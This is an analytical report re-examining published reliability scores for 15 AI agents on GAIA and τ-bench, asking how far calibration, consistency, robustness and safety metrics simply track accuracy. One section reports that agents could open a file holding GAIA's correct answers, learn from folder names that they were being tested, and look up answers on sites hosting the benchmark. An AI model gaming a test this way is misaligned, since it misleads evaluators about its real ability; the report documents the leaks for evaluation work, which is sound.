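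A simpler alternative is to report success rates at fixed task lengths, such as 15 minutes, one hour and four hours, as Nguyen and Fithian do in one of their charts. These rates rise with capability and are not meant to be independent of it, but a deployer can use them to see how often a model succeeds on tasks of the length it will receive.

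## Are the published reliability scores in fact independent of accuracy?

Several of the published reliability scores are not independent of accuracy. In Princeton University's results for 15 agents, calibration, the Brier score, compliance and the overall reliability score all rise steeply with accuracy. Most of the other metrics have a weak or uncertain relation to it. All correlations and other calculations in this section are this report's own, based on the published tables.

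The table covers six entries from OpenAI (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.2 with and without extra reasoning), four from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash) and five from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7). Each figure averages an agent's results on GAIA and τ-bench. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Provider*, which lists Google's results separately, gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.2% on GAIA and 82.1% on τ-bench, so the table shows 79.1%.

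| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Robustness | Brier score | Calibration | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
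| 66.5% | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 62.2% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 49.9% | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 46.7% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 44.2% | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| 27.9% | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
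| 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

The last column is calculated from accuracy and calibration, as explained below.

### Correlations with accuracy

| Score | Correlation with accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.93 | 0.80 to 0.98 |
| Overall reliability | 0.92 | 0.76 to 0.97 |
| Calibration | 0.91 | 0.73 to 0.97 |
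| Compliance | 0.83 | 0.55 to 0.94 |
| Discrimination | 0.53 | 0.02 to 0.82 |
| Environment robustness | 0.52 | 0.01 to 0.81 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.43 | −0.11 to 0.77 |
| Resource consistency | 0.41 | −0.13 to 0.76 |
| Robustness (average of three) | 0.31 | −0.24 to 0.71 |
| Harm severity | 0.28 | −0.27 to 0.69 |
| Trajectory consistency (sequence) | 0.26 | −0.29 to 0.68 |
| Trajectory consistency (distribution) | 0.16 | −0.38 to 0.62 |
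| Prompt robustness | 0.12 | −0.41 to 0.60 |
| Fault robustness | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 |

The top four correlations are clearly positive. For most of the others, the data are compatible with anything from a slight negative relation to a strong positive one. The intervals understate the uncertainty because they are calculated as if the 15 agents were independent. The agents come from three developers, and two are the same model at different reasoning settings.

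Removing a single agent can change the weaker correlations a great deal. Without Claude 3 Haiku, the least accurate of the 15, the correlation for outcome consistency rises from 0.43 to 0.66, and the one for the order of actions falls from 0.26 to −0.05.

### The U-shape in outcome consistency

Plotted against accuracy, the published outcome consistency scores form the U-shape that the formula predicts. The lowest score, 0.55, belongs to an agent with 50.3% accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.80 at 16.7% accuracy, and the three agents with 79% or 80% accuracy score between 0.81 and 0.87. The scores have a correlation of 0.80 with (2P − 1)², the minimum score at accuracy P, and 0.43 with accuracy itself.

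Rabanser and colleagues noticed part of this and attributed some models' higher consistency on GAIA's harder tasks to their low accuracy there. But accuracy doesn't fully determine the score. An agent with 49.9% accuracy scores 0.67, while the agent next to it in the table scores 0.55.

Rescaling each score between its minimum and 1, which gives the intraclass correlation (ICC), should remove the effect of the U-shape. *Benchmark* has the GAIA figures needed to do this. Claude 3 Haiku and an agent with 68.5% accuracy both have an outcome consistency of 0.84 on GAIA. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy there is only 12.9%, so it couldn't have scored below 0.55, and its ICC is 0.64. The other agent's is 0.81. (With five runs per task, these estimates are all somewhat too high, but the bias doesn't affect the correlation.)

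Across the 15 agents, the correlation with GAIA accuracy rises from 0.31 for raw outcome consistency to 0.52 for the ICC. The positive relation was harder to see in the raw score because weak agents scored high by failing consistently. More accurate agents may fail more predictably, or GAIA's tasks may just vary more in difficulty for them. The interval for the ICC correlation, 0.01 to 0.82, is too wide to tell how strong the relation is.

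### Is better calibration just higher accuracy?

An agent's calibration error is at least as large as the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy. Adding the error to accuracy therefore gives an upper limit on the agent's average confidence, shown in the last column of the first table. This limit is between 0.70 and 1.00 for every agent. It is at least 0.82 for the six most accurate agents and at most 0.85 for the three least accurate, so the column contains no evidence that confidence falls as accuracy rises.

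The true average can be lower than this limit, but for overconfident agents the two should be close. For the GPT-5.2-Codex agent that Kaddour and colleagues tested, the limit was 77% and the true average was 73%.

The limit should be a reasonable estimate on τ-bench, because all 15 agents were severely overconfident there. The table uses results from four pages of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, including *GPT-5.5* and *Claude 3 Haiku*. Some figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash come from subtracting GAIA results from the two-benchmark averages.

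| Agent on τ-bench | Accuracy | Calibration | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60% | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Calibration rises from 0.33 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.89 for GPT-5.5, almost entirely because GPT-5.5 succeeds more often. The two models were probably about equally confident. Confidence also affects calibration. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 have nearly equal accuracy, but GPT-5.2 is better calibrated because it is less confident.

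The GAIA results are stronger evidence of real differences. GPT-5.2 has 33.2% accuracy and a calibration score of 0.81, so its average confidence was at most 52%. Three other agents with accuracies between 30% and 35% have calibration scores of only 0.60 to 0.66.

Claude Opus 4.7 is an exception to the pattern of overconfidence. Rabanser and colleagues report that it was the only model that was consistently underconfident on GAIA. The agent that fits this description has 73.3% accuracy and a calibration score of 0.76, so its average confidence was about 49%. Its limit of 0.94 in the first table is therefore much too high. Its average confidence across both benchmarks was probably closer to 0.70.

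Rabanser and colleagues are right that some newer models are less overconfident, but the calibration scores make this change look more widespread than it is. Agents look worse on the Brier skill score, which compares an agent's confidence ratings with always quoting its average success rate. On GAIA, the score is clearly positive for only two agents, GPT-5.5 (0.14) and one that appears to be Claude Opus 4.5 (0.26).

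### Discrimination points in opposite directions

The correlation of 0.53 between discrimination and accuracy combines results from two benchmarks. The correlation is about 0.8 on τ-bench and −0.32 on GAIA. With 15 agents, the GAIA result is compatible with no relation.

Part of the τ-bench correlation comes from weak agents whose confidence ratings predicted success worse than chance. Claude 3 Haiku's discrimination was 0.41, meaning it tended to be more confident when it failed than when it succeeded. GPT-5.5 scored 0.72. On GAIA, by contrast, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest accuracy (79.2%) and the lowest discrimination (0.57).

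If discrimination rose automatically with accuracy, it should have done so on both benchmarks. These results fit the earlier point that discrimination depends on which tasks an agent fails and whether those failures are easy to anticipate. They also show why averaging two benchmarks before calculating a correlation is risky.

### Robustness scores near the ceiling

Twelve of the 15 agents have an average robustness score between 0.92 and 0.99. The other three score 0.84 or 0.85, and their accuracies are between 44% and 53%. Because the scores of the twelve vary so little, the correlation of 0.31 between robustness and accuracy depends mostly on those three.

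The three parts of the average also differ in how strongly they correlate with accuracy. Fault robustness barely correlates with it (0.05), but 12 agents score at least 0.95 on fault robustness, so the test could hardly have revealed a correlation. Environment robustness correlates with accuracy at 0.52, which may mean that stronger agents cope better with altered interfaces or that the accuracy ratio favours them.

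Prompt robustness is the most informative of the three because its scores vary the most, from 0.76 to 0.96. Its correlation with accuracy is only 0.12. GPT-5.5 scores 0.95 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.80, while an agent with 27.6% accuracy scores 0.91. However, noise and the cap on the ratio also affect these scores, so the low correlation doesn't show that the metric measures robustness alone.

### Two safety scores with different problems

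Compliance with the rules rises with accuracy across the whole group of agents, but an agent can follow the rules without solving the task. Nearly all the variation in compliance comes from τ-bench, because every agent complied in at least 98% of tasks on GAIA. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku complied in 36% of tasks and GPT-5.5 in 94%. GPT-5.2 complied in 95%, although its accuracy was about 20 points lower than GPT-5.5's.

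Harm severity has a low correlation with accuracy because several agents' severity scores depend on very few violations, which makes the low correlation less reassuring. On GAIA, ten agents score exactly 0.50 and five score exactly 1.00, the score for an agent with no violations. Several of the agents with 0.50 have a compliance score that rounds to 1.00, so they committed very few violations.

The same five agents have the highest severity scores in the two-benchmark average, from 0.69 to 0.88, and no other agent scores above 0.50. The ranking therefore depends mainly on whether a judge model found any violation on GAIA, which is closer to measuring frequency than severity. The metric's apparent independence from accuracy may be almost entirely noise.

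### Why the overall score follows accuracy

The Brier score counts for a third of the overall score. Consistency and robustness also count for a third each, but both are averages of three parts, so outcome consistency and each robustness ratio count for only a ninth.

The Brier score also varies most across agents, from 0.43 to 0.84, whereas consistency ranges from 0.69 to 0.84 and robustness from 0.84 to 0.99. A component on which all agents score about the same adds little to the differences between their overall scores, whatever its official weight. About three-quarters of the overall score's rise with accuracy comes from the Brier score.

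The overall reliability score correlates strongly with accuracy (0.92) largely because it includes the Brier score. Without the Brier score, the average of consistency and robustness has a correlation of only 0.55 with accuracy. If discrimination replaces the Brier score, the correlation is 0.71, and the overall score rises less than half as fast with accuracy.

The table can also be used to check for double counting, as the reviewer on PREreview requested. Across the 15 agents, the correlation is 0.42 between consistency and the Brier score, 0.29 between robustness and the Brier score, and 0.17 between consistency and robustness. After adjustment for accuracy, the three partial correlations are −0.26, 0.00 and 0.01. There is no sign that the dimensions are related except through their link with accuracy, though the sample is too small to rule out moderate relations.

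Calibration and the Brier score have a correlation of 0.99, so Rabanser and colleagues were right to leave calibration out of the average. It also means that, for these agents, the "predictability" part of the overall score is almost entirely a calibration score and barely measures whether an agent can identify its own failures.

The same reviewer objected to equal weights because a bank would care more about rule violations than about unsteady costs, while a research assistant's users might care more about the costs. Rabanser and colleagues call the equal weights a default and advise users to look at the metrics that matter for their purpose. They acknowledge that the choice of metrics is subjective and that consistency can be undesirable, as in a brainstorming tool that should produce different ideas each time.

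Even the overall reliability score contains some information that accuracy doesn't. An agent with 50.3% accuracy scores 0.80, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 52.8%, scores 0.73. On the fitted line, that difference in reliability would correspond to about 27 points of accuracy. Among the six agents above 65% accuracy, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is only 0.34. But these six all score between 0.84 and 0.87, so the overall score is little help to a buyer choosing among them.

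### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

The study's main finding is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. This is compatible with a correlation of 0.92 between the two because the fitted line is shallow. Overall reliability rises by 0.026 for every ten points of accuracy, or about 0.16 across the 63 points between the least and most accurate agents.

Whether that counts as lagging depends on the scale. Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, is the oldest and least accurate model in the study, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, is the newest and most accurate. The table compares them in three ways.

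| Difference between the oldest and newest model | Accuracy | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points (reliability × 100) | 63 | 16 |
| Share of the gap to a perfect score that the newer model closes | 76% | 52% |
| Standard deviations across the 15 agents | 3.1 | 2.8 |

Accuracy improved about four times as much as reliability by the first measure, one and a half times as much by the second, and only slightly more by the third. None of these is the correct scale, and reliability's lag is much less striking on the last two.

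The reliability score also has little room to rise as agents improve, because it is already high for a weak agent. Claude 3 Haiku fails five times in six and still gets 0.69, helped by a consistency score of 0.72 and a robustness score of 0.92.

Comparing the two benchmarks avoids some of this difficulty, because the reliability formula is the same for both. Overall reliability rises by about 0.033 per ten points of accuracy on τ-bench (correlation about 0.9) and by 0.018 on GAIA (correlation about 0.76). Rabanser and colleagues also found a weaker relation on GAIA, and suggest that reliability is harder to achieve on the open web than in a closed simulation.

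Individual metrics provide better evidence than the overall score that reliability lags behind accuracy. On GAIA, discrimination has not improved with accuracy, and rescaling cannot make a flat or falling trend rise. The same is true of trajectory consistency once Claude 3 Haiku is excluded.

The overall score can also hide changes that offset each other. Princeton University reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The two agents that best fit Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 have overall scores of 0.85 and 0.84, and both have a consistency of 0.81. Robustness rose from 0.91 to 0.99, mostly because the newer model handles reworded instructions better, while the Brier score fell from 0.84 to 0.73 because the model became underconfident. A deployer might welcome the gain in robustness and hardly mind the underconfidence, which leads to unnecessary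 checks rather than undetected failures.

### Agents that could find the answers

Accuracy itself was less trustworthy in the preprint. While preparing the final version, Princeton University found three ways in which agents could get at GAIA's answers or learn that they were taking the test:

- **An answer file:** The file that held each question also held the correct answer, and the agent could open it. The new version removes the answer.
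- **A revealing folder name:** The paths to attached documents contained the name of the benchmark. The new version hides it.
- **Copies on the web:** In many cases, agents went straight to a known website that hosts GAIA's questions and answers. The new version blocks common sites of this kind, though an agent might still find a less common one.

Such leaks can raise reliability scores as well as accuracy. An agent that looks up the answer will probably succeed in every run, and rewording the question won't matter if the agent still finds the right entry. Agents that are better at searching may also be better at finding leaked answers, which would strengthen the correlation between accuracy and reliability scores without any real improvement in either.

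The group also repaired faults that made tasks needlessly hard, such as a missing software component that had caused agents to fail every task with an Excel file. Like a wrong answer key, such a fault lowers accuracy but can raise outcome consistency. Both kinds of error are reasons to read the run records before interpreting a correlation.

### Models released since

Princeton University says it did not have time to evaluate Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced that model's successor, Claude Opus 5, in July. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5 and compares it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which are also missing from the table.

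The fitted line gives a rough standard for judging such models once results are available. It predicts an overall reliability of about 0.88 for an agent with 90% accuracy on these two benchmarks. That would be the highest score in the table, but it would only match the existing trend. A score well above 0.88 would suggest that reliability had improved more than it usually does with higher accuracy, although 90% lies outside the range of the data and the trend may not continue that far.
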